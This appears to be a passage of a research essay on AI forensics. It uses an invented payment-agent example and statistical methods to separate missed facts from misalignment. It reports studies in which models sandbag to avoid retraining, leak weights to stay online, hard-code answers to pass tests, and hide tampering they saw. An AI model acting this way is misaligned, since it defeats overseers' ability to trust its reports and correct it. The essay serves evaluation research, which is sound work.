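Yet some cases in the same study might be misses. Without any pressure, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly broke a rule to write test passwords directly into the code, and the judge's results didn't support the idea that they had planned this. Saebo and colleagues suspect a capability failure. Retrieval failure would fit, but the models could also have been following a secure-coding habit without mentioning it.

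### An experiment to close the gap

A better test would separate examples of profit-seeking from statements that could be mistaken for the goal. It could use four histories of equal length, each followed by the same portfolio and the same ten trading steps.

| History before the switch | If the agent picks out the wrong goal | If the agent imitates earlier trades |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market reports | Little drift | Little drift |
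| Market reports and memos that state other funds' goals or outdated goals | Drift | Little drift |
| The agent's profit-seeking trades, with every statement of a goal removed | Little drift | Drift |
| The full history | Drift | Drift |

If drift appears with the market reports alone, realistic text can cause it without look-alike goals or trades to copy. If it appears only with the full history, the two causes may have to act together.

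The researchers should also ask separate copies of the agent recall questions, which would help interpret the result. The questions should cover what the agent was instructed to do after the fund reaches $5 billion, whether it was instructed to sell old investments, and which goal it is following now. An agent that answers the first two correctly and names profit in the third hasn't forgotten its instructions. The researchers should also check whether the agent looked up the fund's size. If it didn't, it may not have known it was time to switch.

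Another version would move the instruction closer to the switch without changing its wording. Every version should put the instruction in a message from management, because moving it out of the system prompt would also change its authority. If moving the instruction closer reduces drift only when the history contains other goals, that would suggest the agent is confusing the goals.

Adding a reminder would be less informative. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that restating the goal reduced drift in conversations, but a reminder can correct imitation as well as retrieval failure. In another of Serval's experiments, the researcher changed one number in the model's earlier output, and the model copied the error forward in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before every later record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all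 20.

The experiment should use several recorded histories for each model and run to at least 90,000 tokens, the length the original ablations left out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B would be good models to start with, because both still failed in some of Menon and colleagues' tests, and the experiment can't identify the cause of drift in a model that never drifts.

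## Estimating how much of the misbehavior comes from missed facts

An experiment can show that missed facts cause some of an agent's misbehavior, but a developer deciding what to fix also needs to know how much of it they cause. Asking a recall question in every run helps the investigator estimate this, because the answers show how often the agent misbehaved when it had missed the fact and when it had noticed it.

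### The payment example in numbers

Suppose an investigator runs the payment scenario 100 times. In each run, a copy of the agent answers a recall question about the lawyers' hold just before the payment. The investigator then sorts the runs by the copy's answer. The counts below are invented.

| | Runs | Runs in which the agent paid | Payment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the hold | 10 | 6 | 60% |
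| Noticed the hold | 90 | 24 | 26.7% |
| All runs | 100 | 30 | 30% |

As in the ceiling test, the overall rate of violations (V) is a sum over the two kinds of run:

P(V) = P(noticed) × P(V | noticed) + P(missed) × P(V | missed) = 0.9 × 0.267 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.30

The miss rate alone would limit missed facts to 10 of the 30 points. Knowing both payment rates gives a sharper answer. Had the agent noticed the hold in every run, it would presumably have paid in about 26.7% of them. Missed facts therefore account for about 3.3 of the 30 points:

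P(V) − P(V | noticed) = P(missed) × [P(V | missed) − P(V | noticed)]

Epidemiologists use this subtraction to estimate how much of a disease comes from a risk factor such as smoking. They divide the result by the overall rate to get the attributable fraction (Levine, *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, 2006). Here the fraction is 3.3 / 30, or about 11%.

A cruder estimate is 20%, because the agent had missed the hold in 6 of the 30 violations. But this agent also pays in 26.7% of the runs where it has noticed the hold. At that rate, about 2.7 of the ten runs with a miss would have ended in a payment anyway, so the misses added about 3.3 payments.

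An agent can't defy a message it missed, so none of the six payments was defiance, and a count of possible misalignment cases should exclude all six. But a developer considering spending money on better retrieval should expect it to prevent only about three of them.

Even that assumes a fix that only makes the agent notice the hold. Levine argues that an attributable fraction means little as a forecast unless someone can name an intervention that works this way. A reminder next to the invoice also adds emphasis, so it might stop some agents that had already noticed the hold.

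The other 89% shouldn't all be attributed to misalignment either, because some of those agents may have noticed the hold without realizing that it covered this invoice. Levine also points out that the shares of different causes can add up to more than 100%, since one case may need several causes at once. If the agent pays only when it has missed the hold and the vendor is also demanding money, removing either cause would prevent the payment, so the payment counts fully toward the share of each.

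### Confidence intervals

Only ten runs had a miss, so the true payment rate in such runs could be anywhere from 31% to 83%. The rate in the other runs could be from 19% to 37%. The 95% interval for the 3.3 points runs from about 0 to about 7.5 points, and the upper end is roughly a quarter of all violations. If the investigator sorted the runs correctly, missed facts are very unlikely to be the main cause of the payments, but these counts are only weak evidence that missed facts contribute at all.

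The usual way to calculate such intervals is to add and subtract about two standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested this method on simulated evaluations and found that it usually understates the uncertainty in small samples. With 100 data points, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It works especially badly near 0% and 100%. If the agent had paid in all ten runs with a miss, the usual method would give a rate of exactly 100% with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, gives 72% to 100%. (The ranges above for the two payment rates are Wilson intervals. The range for the 3.3 points comes from a Bayesian calculation, their other recommendation.)

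All these intervals assume that the runs are independent. If the investigator used ten mailboxes with ten runs each, one confusing mailbox could cause several misses. With a correlation of 0.2 between runs on the same mailbox, 100 runs contain about as much information as 36 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard correction for such clusters gives unreliable intervals in small samples.

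The investigator would need about 1,400 independent runs to get the estimate to within one point either way. About two-thirds of the variance comes from the payment rate in the ten runs with a miss, so measuring that rate more precisely may improve the estimate with fewer runs. To do this, the investigator can delete the lawyers' message, run the scenario a few hundred times and measure how often the agent pays when it doesn't know about the hold.

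The runs without the message also provide a check on the 60% figure. Paying invoices is the agent's job, so without the message it should pay almost every time. If it pays in 95% of those runs but in only 60% of the runs where it missed the message, the runs with a miss were probably unusual in some other way. Perhaps the agent had so much trouble keeping track of the mail that it sometimes overlooked the invoice too.

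### Hidden differences between runs

The estimate treats runs with and without a miss as otherwise alike, which they may not be. Suppose 20 of the 100 runs used difficult mailboxes, where the mail was confusing and the vendor was threatening to stop deliveries.

| Mailbox | Missed the hold | Noticed the hold |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult (20 runs) | 6 of 10 paid | 6 of 10 paid |
| Easy (80 runs) | No such runs | 18 of 80 paid |
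| All (100 runs) | 6 of 10 paid | 24 of 90 paid |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still attributes 3.3 points to missed facts. But in the difficult mailboxes the agent paid equally often whether or not it had noticed the hold, so there is no sign that the misses caused any payments. This is an example of confounding, because the difficult mailboxes made the agent more likely both to miss the hold and to pay. Confounding can also push the estimate down, for example if agents that lose track of the hold tend to lose track of the invoice as well.

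An investigator who has recorded the difference can correct for it. The attributable fraction can also be written as

share of violations with a miss × (1 − 1 / RR)

where RR, the risk ratio, is the payment rate after a miss divided by the rate without one. In the original example, RR is 60 / 26.7 = 2.25, and 0.20 × (1 − 1 / 2.25) is again 11%. This version starts from the crude 6 of 30 and removes the payments that would have happened anyway. The investigator can then replace 2.25 with a ratio measured among similar mailboxes. In the table that ratio is 1, so the attributable fraction falls to zero.

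Another common formula starts from the share of all runs that had a miss. Masters and Reither (2019), in *Accounting for biases in survey-based estimates of population attributable fractions*, say that this formula is biased by confounding. The version above can account for recorded differences.

Neither formula corrects for differences that nobody recorded. An experiment that randomly assigns input versions is safer because a difficult mailbox is then about equally likely in every version.

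### Errors in the recall question

The recall question will also put some runs in the wrong group. The table shows what the same answers would mean under different errors.

| Error | Actually missed the hold | Actually noticed the hold | Points due to missed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 runs, 6 paid | 90 runs, 24 paid | 3.3 |
| Half of the agents that missed the hold found it when asked | 20 runs, 12 paid | 80 runs, 18 paid | 7.5 |
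| 5% of the agents that noticed the hold failed to report it | About 5 runs, nearly all paid | About 95 runs, 25 paid | 3.3 |
| Three agents noticed the hold, paid and then denied knowing about it | 7 runs, 3 paid | 93 runs, 27 paid | 1.0 |

The estimate of 3.3 points is less than half the true figure because the first error counts some agents that missed the hold as having noticed it, which raises the payment rate in the group counted as noticing. The 5% error doesn't bias the estimate, which depends only on that group's payment rate and the overall rate. It moves some agents that noticed the hold out of the group, but those that remain still pay at the same rate.

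This follows from a general result in *Attributable risk* (Wacholder, Benichou and colleagues, 1994), which showed that the estimate is unbiased if no exposed subject is classified as unexposed (here, if no run that missed the hold is counted as having noticed it) and the classification errors are unrelated to the outcome. *Bayesian Estimation of Pneumonia Etiology* found in simulations that the attributable fraction is too low in the opposite case, when a test misses some true infections and so counts infected people as uninfected.

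For this estimate, the investigator should ask the agent an open question and count the hold as missed unless the agent clearly reports it. The estimate then covers facts that the agent missed or only half noticed.

The agents that lied break the second condition, because their errors depend on whether they paid. Their errors make missed facts look more important than they were, but errors of this kind can bias a result in either direction. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated a test that detected 97.5% of infections in one group and 92.5% in the other. The estimated odds ratio was typically 9% too high or 4% too low, depending on whether the test worked better in vaccinated or unvaccinated people.

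If the investigator knows how often the recall question is wrong, they can correct the miss rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula from medical screening to correct scores when one language model grades another's answers. Applied to the recall question, it is

true miss rate = (observed miss rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

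Sensitivity is the share of real misses that the question detects, and specificity is the share of agents that noticed the hold that are correctly counted as having noticed it. If the observed miss rate is 10%, sensitivity is 50% and specificity is 100%, the true miss rate is 20%, as in the table's second row. The earlier correction for lucky guesses on a multiple-choice question is a special case of this formula.

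These error rates are hard to measure. For specificity, the investigator can use runs in which the agent wrote about the hold shortly before the payment, and count how often its copies report it. Sensitivity is harder because nobody can be sure that an agent missed a message. One option is to plant a harmless instruction, such as copying the office manager on receipts, and question the agents that didn't follow it. Some of them will have noticed the instruction and failed to apply it, so this method probably underestimates sensitivity.

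Measuring the error rates of a poor recall question also takes many labeled answers. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge recognizes 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. Even with unlimited test data, they need about 200 labeled answers to get an interval less than 10 points wide, and a 10-point interval is still three times the size of the effect in the payment example. The investigator should also measure the error rates on the same model that runs the agent, since *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that sharing one set of error rates across models requires justification.

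### From a rate to a single payment

An investigation usually starts with one incident, and an attributable fraction of 11% does not establish an 11% chance that a missed fact caused it. Courts face the same problem when they decide whether an exposure caused one person's illness. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, discuss interpreting the attributable fraction as the probability of causation in a single case, and *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes a closely related confusion as a common fallacy.

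The 11% is an average over all 30 payments, and the investigator will usually know more about the particular incident. If copies made from that incident's transcript show that the agent had noticed the hold, a miss didn't cause the payment. If they show that it had missed the hold, the chance that the miss caused the payment is at least (60 − 26.7) / 60, or about 56%, assuming no hidden differences between runs.

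The true figure could be higher, because a miss might sometimes prevent a payment. An agent that noticed the hold might pay early to get around it, while one that missed it would wait for the due date. If misses prevented some payments, they must have caused more than 3.3 of the six to produce the same total. Levine, citing Greenland and Robins, notes that the attributable fraction usually greatly underestimates the share of cases in which the cause played a part.

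### When missed facts reduce harm

Sometimes the estimate is negative, because the agent would have done more harm if it had found all the facts. This happened in the simulated mailboxes of Jaipersaud and Creager, where Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could protect its goal only by doing something harmful. In one of the 94 conflicts, the agent would go offline for ten minutes unless it sent secret model weights to an outside panel.

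The table also shows the two factors that multiply to give each harmful-action rate. A run reaches a decision if the model ends by either choosing the harmful action or refusing it and accepting the loss of its goal. Each row covers 1,880 runs.

| What the model had to discover | Runs that reached a decision | Harmful share of decisions | Harmful-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.8% | 59.0% | 45.3% |
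| Which action would protect the goal | 58.5% | 43.4% | 25.4% |
| The facts and the action | 15.8% | 17.6% | 2.8% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the messages were already open. If a model notices everything in eight short open messages, its expected harmful-action rate when it has all the facts is 25.4%. On that assumption, having to find the facts lowered the rate by 22.6 points, to 2.8%.

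Of the runs with unopened messages, about 13% ended in a refusal and 84% reached no decision, so most of the harmless runs were not refusals.

The harmful share of decisions also fell between the last two rows, from 43.4% to 17.6%, so the lack of decisions isn't the whole explanation. That fall is less certain. The 17.6% excludes 25 of the 94 conflicts because no run with unopened messages reached a decision in them. When Jaipersaud and Creager allowed for the possibility that other goals and harms would give different results, the interval for the fall in the harmful share included zero, while the fall in decisions remained clear.

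The same split can show that a change came mostly from the model's choices. In another experiment, the model saw all the facts in one prompt and either described its next action in a sentence or issued it as a tool call. The share of responses that reached a decision fell only slightly, from 91.7% for sentences to 86.9% for tool calls, but the share of those decisions that were harmful rose from 52.1% to 84.9%.

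In one published run from the mailbox with unopened messages, the model failed to find the conflict. It listed its inbox, which included the subject line "Adverse continuity finding closes at 16:30", but opened a different message about a contact in the security team and ended the task with the status "no action needed". Only 15 of the 1,880 runs reached the limit of 16 tool calls, so the limit rarely cut a run short.

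The 84% still overstates how often the model missed the conflict. Runs without a decision include those in which the model chose a safe alternative or passed the problem to someone else. Even with every message open, 41.5% of runs ended without a decision. A tester could separate these cases by checking the tool calls to see which messages the model opened.

The 25.4% may also be too high. One author checked ten runs from each mailbox. He agreed with the language model's label on all ten runs with unopened messages, but on only six of the ten where the messages were open and the agent had to work out the action. In three of the other four, the language model had labeled a polite request as a threat.

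These results come from one 2024 model, so they can't show how often a current model would miss a conflict. They also don't measure long-context retrieval failure, because an unopened message was never in the input.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), a study of ten models, supports the broader warning that harmless runs are not always refusals. The models received harmful requests along with a web page that would help carry them out. When the requests were translated from English into Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, the harmful share of answers from four small open models fell from 64.3% to 52.7%. Refusals stayed at about 25% of answers, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%.

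In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to summarize each request, which works much like a recall question. Excluding requests to reproduce copyrighted text, the rate of harm on requests the small models understood was about the same in English (67.9%) as in the other languages (71.0%). On requests they didn't understand, it fell from 63.8% to 53.7%. The lower rate of harm therefore seems to come mainly from poor comprehension. However, a language model sorted the answers into refusals and failures, and nobody checked its labels by hand.

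The six larger models did better, with refusals making up most of their harmless answers in every language. But among the four commercial models, the share of harmless answers that were unusable rose from 5.5% in English to 27.8% in Igbo.

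## What it proves when an edit removes the behavior

Suppose the investigator moves the lawyers' message close to the invoice and payments fall from 40% of runs to 2%, while a sham edit leaves them near 40%. The message's position therefore affects whether the agent pays. The simplest explanation is that the agent had been missing the message, but an agent that knew about the hold all along might also stop paying when the message moves.

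### Other reasons the payments might stop

The move may have added emphasis, as a reminder can. Anthropic's reminder to Claude Mythos 5 worked much better at the end of the input than three turns earlier, even though the model probably hadn't lost track of it in three turns.

The payment agent has reasons both to pay and to wait, and moving the message closer may also have strengthened the case for waiting just enough to change its decision. Edits often change behavior without supplying a fact that the model lacked. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that prompting rarely stopped it, but that most of the cheating disappeared when the model had to play against a human. Adding an opponent is unlikely to have alerted Gemini to a rule it had overlooked.

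*When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with seven open-weight models. The models received facts and filing rules in a single turn and had to write a record, such as a tax report. When the prompt also implied that the organization reported things differently, the average share of false records rose from 1.2% to 24.8%. Deleting that part of the prompt would remove most of the false records, even though the models had the true facts in both versions.

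Finally, the move may have made the agent suspect a test. A hold right beside the invoice it blocks looks planted, and an agent might behave well because it thinks it is being watched. Qi and colleagues found that telling models about the evaluation tended to reduce false records and the use of forbidden tools, though only weakly. Suspicion alone would presumably have a smaller effect, so this is probably the least likely of these explanations for a drop from 40% to 2%.

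The drop is weaker evidence that the agent had missed the message if the move would often stop payments even by an agent that knew about the hold. Suppose the investigator starts with even odds of a miss and expects the move to stop the payments 95% of the time if there was one. The probability of a miss then rises to 76% if the move would also stop 30% of agents that knew, but only to 61% if it would stop 60% of them.

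### The dispute over o3

Researchers have argued about this kind of inference in a case where the proposed innocent explanation was that two models had misunderstood what the user wanted. Neither side suggested that the models had lost a fact in a long input.

*Why Did My Model Do That?* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 on easy arithmetic. A documentation file contained a warning that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would be trained further to remove its knowledge of arithmetic. R1 sandbagged, meaning it deliberately scored low, in 60.5% of runs, and o3 in 31.6%. When the warning applied to low scores instead, the rate was about 1%, so the arithmetic wasn't too hard for the models.

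R1's written reasoning suggested confusion. The prompt said the user wanted to determine whether the model could be deployed. R1 took deployment to be the goal and worked out that it had to get at least five of the ten questions wrong. It referred to the 50% threshold several times, so it had found the warning.

Singh and colleagues then made edits to clarify what the user wanted, without telling the models to do their best. One edit removed the line about deployment, marked the warning as a comment for developers and made the file longer. Another moved the warning into a list of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied but models weren't supposed to see it. The combined edits cut R1's sandbagging to 4.2% and o3's to zero. They concluded that confusion about the user's intent explained nearly all the sandbagging in both models. Elsewhere in the post they were less confident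 about o3, because they couldn't read its full reasoning.

Bronson Schoen, who had worked on an earlier study of o3, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, objected to the conclusion about o3. He was willing to bet that some combination of edits can almost always make a misbehavior disappear. He expected this to work even on a model built to sandbag, so he didn't count the disappearance as evidence of confusion.

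He also pointed out that o3 sandbagged in his study when a high score threatened its deployment or its abilities, but not when a high score had other consequences. A member of Singh's team replied that confusion could produce the same pattern. If the prompt is about deployment, a threat to deployment conflicts with it, but a warning that the developers would be fired does not, so the model has no conflict to be confused by. The team member asked what happened when the prompt didn't mention deployment.

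Schoen had already run that comparison, with a sample size of 200, and posted the results. Without the deployment line, o3 still sandbagged by a statistically significant amount in many versions of the prompt when the consequence threatened its deployment or abilities. With the control consequences, the accuracy gap was never statistically significant, and it was exactly zero in all but one case.

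The team member accepted that these results answered the objection, and had already withdrawn the strongest wording, saying the team regretted it and would happily strike it out. The revised position was that o3's behavior in the team's own scenario was consistent with confusion, "but far from conclusive". The team remained confident about R1, on which Schoen had no firm view.

They still disagreed about how much of o3's sandbagging came from a preference for being deployed or keeping its abilities. Schoen's paper claimed only that some of it did. The team member found that plausible but doubted there was strong evidence that such a preference drove the behavior. The two studies also used different documentation, so a result from one may not hold in the other.

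Schoen and the team also disagreed about how much the edits proved. The team had developed them on R1 and applied them unchanged to o3, so it hadn't searched through dozens of edits for one that worked. Schoen objected that an investigation that looked careful had cleared o3 when further experiments suggested the opposite conclusion. He didn't accuse the team of searching for a favorable edit.

I think both sets of results can be right. Perhaps o3 sandbags only when it has something to lose and the instructions could be read as allowing a low score. Removing either condition would then stop the behavior, so each could be called its cause. The edits would show that the ambiguity was necessary in that scenario, but not that o3 had no motive.

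The payment agent could work the same way. It might have a motive to pay but act on that motive only when the prohibition is old enough to ignore. Moving the message would then stop the payments, just as it would if the agent had missed the prohibition.

Schoen's bet is most worrying when an investigator tries many edits. Suppose each edit unrelated to the real cause has an independent 10% chance of removing the behavior anyway. An investigator who tries 20 such edits has an 88% chance of finding at least one that removes it. This is a good reason to choose the main edit before seeing results, and to report all the edits that failed.

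### Fixing predictions in advance

*Model Incrimination* takes hypotheses from the model's reasoning and tests them with edits, to keep investigators from settling on the first explanation that fits. Since nobody can look up the true cause, the paper's standard of evidence is agreement among independent experiments.

A hypothesis becomes much more convincing when it correctly predicts results that its rivals don't. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking worked around a type checker to commit code without fixing the errors. One hypothesis was that the model avoided the work because there was a lot of it. If so, it should use the workaround less often as the number of errors falls, and the investigators found a smooth decline. A rival hypothesis was that Kimi mistakenly thought it wasn't supposed to fix the errors. In that case, it should sometimes advise against fixing them when someone describes the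 situation from outside, but it never did.

The investigators then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. If it did, they expected it to hide the workaround by choosing a code review too narrow to find it. Kimi never chose the narrow review more often after a workaround than without one. The investigators treated this as only weak evidence that Kimi didn't know, because it might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to cover up the workaround. The forensics post recommends changing one's mind very little after a failed prediction, unless there is good reason to think the experiment would have detected the effect.

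*Would this change your answer?* gives another persuasive example. Gemma 3 27B misread a short function whose parameters were called "max" and "min", and gave the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, and other neutral names suppressed it, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of the letters "a" and "b". Even so, the researchers used only the measured effects of edits as ground truth, because they expected many of the written explanations to be partly wrong. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none of them helped another model predict which edits would change the behavior.

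Edits can fail in less obvious ways too. *Why did my model do that?* describes several that misled the researchers at first:

- They told R1 directly that the test was meant to measure its maximum ability in math. It still sandbagged in 34.9% of runs. In one, it repeated the new sentence, gave the documentation priority and wrote, "we will intentionally answer 5 correctly and 5 incorrectly."
- They turned a formal test into a casual guessing game, and Kimi K2 Thinking's cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. Its reasoning showed that the casual setting had also encouraged it to look for a hidden trick, so the formality of the test may have mattered more than the drop suggests.
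- Kimi K2.5 often warned investors about a company in Myanmar whose main client used its product for surveillance. Moving the company to Sweden hardly changed the rate, which went from 65% to 59%. After the researchers had removed several other reasons for a warning, the same move cut the rate from 19% to 3%.

The first case is awkward for both sides. Singh and colleagues read it as a clarification that hadn't worked. But a model that has just repeated what the user wants, and then plans its wrong answers, looks less confused than it did before. (R1 had plainly found the sentence, so this was not a retrieval failure either.)

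For the payment agent, the investigator can write down predictions like these before running anything, along with the size of change that will count.

| Experiment | If the agent missed the hold | If it knew about the hold and had a motive to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ask copies, just before the payment, what they should take into account | Few mention the hold | Most mention it, unless they conceal it |
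| Plant a harmless instruction next to the original message | The agent misses it about as often as the hold | The agent follows it much more often than it respects the hold |
| Remove the vendor's threat to stop deliveries | Payments hardly change | Payments fall, if the threat was the motive |
| Move the message near the invoice and make the threat worse | Payments stay low | Payments rise again, if the threat was the motive |

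The experiments with the threat resemble Schoen's test of consequences. They leave the message unchanged, or keep it easy to find, and change what the agent or its employer stands to lose. An agent that missed the hold would have no reason to weigh it against the threat. But if the payments stayed the same, that would be weak evidence that the agent had no motive, partly because the investigator may have tested the wrong one. Qi and colleagues also found that raising the stakes changed behavior in different directions in different cases.

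To check whether the agent merely suspected a test, the investigator can announce one in both versions. If suspicion explains why the payments stopped, payments should be rare even with the message in its original place. The announcement could also make the agent read more carefully, so the investigator can also check whether more copies report the hold with the announcement than without it.

If moving the message doesn't stop the payments, the investigator should first confirm the edit worked. If 99% of copies report the hold after the move and the agent still pays in 40% of runs, retrieval failure is a very poor explanation for those payments. The agent may instead have thought the hold didn't cover this invoice.

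The experiments also shouldn't share a weakness. A recall question and the agent's written reasoning can both mislead if the agent conceals what it knows, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose three experiments each give a result that is three times as likely if the agent missed the fact as if it didn't. If their errors are independent, the combined results are 27 times as likely, which raises the probability that the agent missed the fact from 50% to 96%. If all three depend on the same doubtful assumption, the combined evidence may be little better than one experiment's, which would raise the probability to only 75%.

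### Unwelcome facts

Schoen also warned that reasoning models will increasingly get away with motivated reasoning and seeming confused. Missing a fact in a long input is a similar excuse. A model might overlook unwelcome facts more often than neutral ones (selective inattention), or it might notice them and claim it hadn't.

Models have concealed facts that they clearly found. In another scenario from Singh and colleagues, R1 read a note in which a previous instance of itself explained that it had replaced a test's questions with trivial ones to keep the results from being used for autonomous weapons. R1 was then asked on a feedback form whether it had seen anything suspicious. It hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs. In two published examples, it discussed the note at length and then answered "NO". When a whistleblowing employee had done the tampering, R1 hid it in only 7.4% of runs. Someone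 who saw only the forms could easily conclude that R1 often missed the note.

Other models don't mention the inconvenient fact. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models programming tasks in which one test contradicted the task. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 runs by making its program pass the bad test. In a search task, for example, it added a line that returned the expected answer for the exact input in that test and used a correct method for all other inputs. It never explained the conflict, but it could hardly have written that line without noticing that the test's expected answer was odd. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 runs, and in 70 of them it explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test.

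Some cases fall between concealing a fact and missing it. *Why do models task game?* describes DeepSeek V4 Pro using rough, motivated calculations to persuade itself that it might have succeeded at a task. When models misrepresent their work, their reasoning often contains no plan to deceive, and the post leaves open whether the misrepresentation is intentional or a habit that happens to mislead. An agent could similarly decide, on little evidence, that a hold had probably expired.

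A model's own account after the fact may not settle which of these happened. Kimi K2 Thinking sometimes cheated at a guessing game by reading the file that held the answer. Asked at the end of its own run, it called this legitimate in 16 of 20 cases. When Singh and colleagues showed it the run and put it in the role of an outside observer, it never called the cheating legitimate. An agent that sincerely says the hold didn't seem important may have formed that judgment only after it paid.

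To find out whether a model misses unwelcome facts more often, the investigator can compare how often the agent reports and acts on an unwelcome fact and a matched neutral one at the same depth, as in the controls for recall questions. An even better test is to keep the lawyers' message exactly the same and change the agent's job. The hold is an obstacle for an agent that has to clear invoices, but just another entry for one that has to list every vendor with special instructions. Because the listing job also directs the agent to the message, both agents should get the same recall question before they start work.

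The test should include a short input as well as a long one. Invented recall rates show how to read the results.

| | Neutral fact, short input | Unwelcome fact, short input | Neutral fact, long input | Unwelcome fact, long input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval failure | 99% | 99% | 85% | 85% |
| Selective inattention | 99% | 99% | 85% | 60% |
| Reluctance to report the fact | 99% | 74% | 85% | 60% |

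Even the second pattern wouldn't prove selective inattention, because a model might conceal a fact only when the input is long enough to excuse missing it. Checking the agent's actions would help. If an agent denies knowing about the hold but splits the payment to stay below the level that needs legal approval, the split shows that it had retrieved that fact. The investigator would also need nearly 200 independent runs for each kind of fact to tell a recall rate of 97% from one of 90%.

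Qi and colleagues made a similar comparison for a different purpose. They asked seven models hazardous questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and harmless questions in the same subjects. Telling the models to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer could facilitate harm lowered accuracy by 19.6 to 39.3 points on the hazardous questions, but by only 0.2 to 3.8 points on the harmless ones. A general loss of ability would have lowered both. But the models were following an instruction, and the questions weren't part of a long input, so this isn't evidence that models selectively overlook facts. It's unclear whether anyone has compared how well models retrieve unwelcome and neutral facts placed at the same depth in a long input.

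If such a gap exists, it would make it harder to distinguish mistakes from misalignment. By the forensics post's definition, an agent that honestly overlooked the hold made a mistake, even if its training had made it worse at noticing facts that get in the way of finishing a task. But the developer couldn't treat this as an ordinary reading problem, because training the model to find facts in general might raise both recall rates without narrowing the gap.
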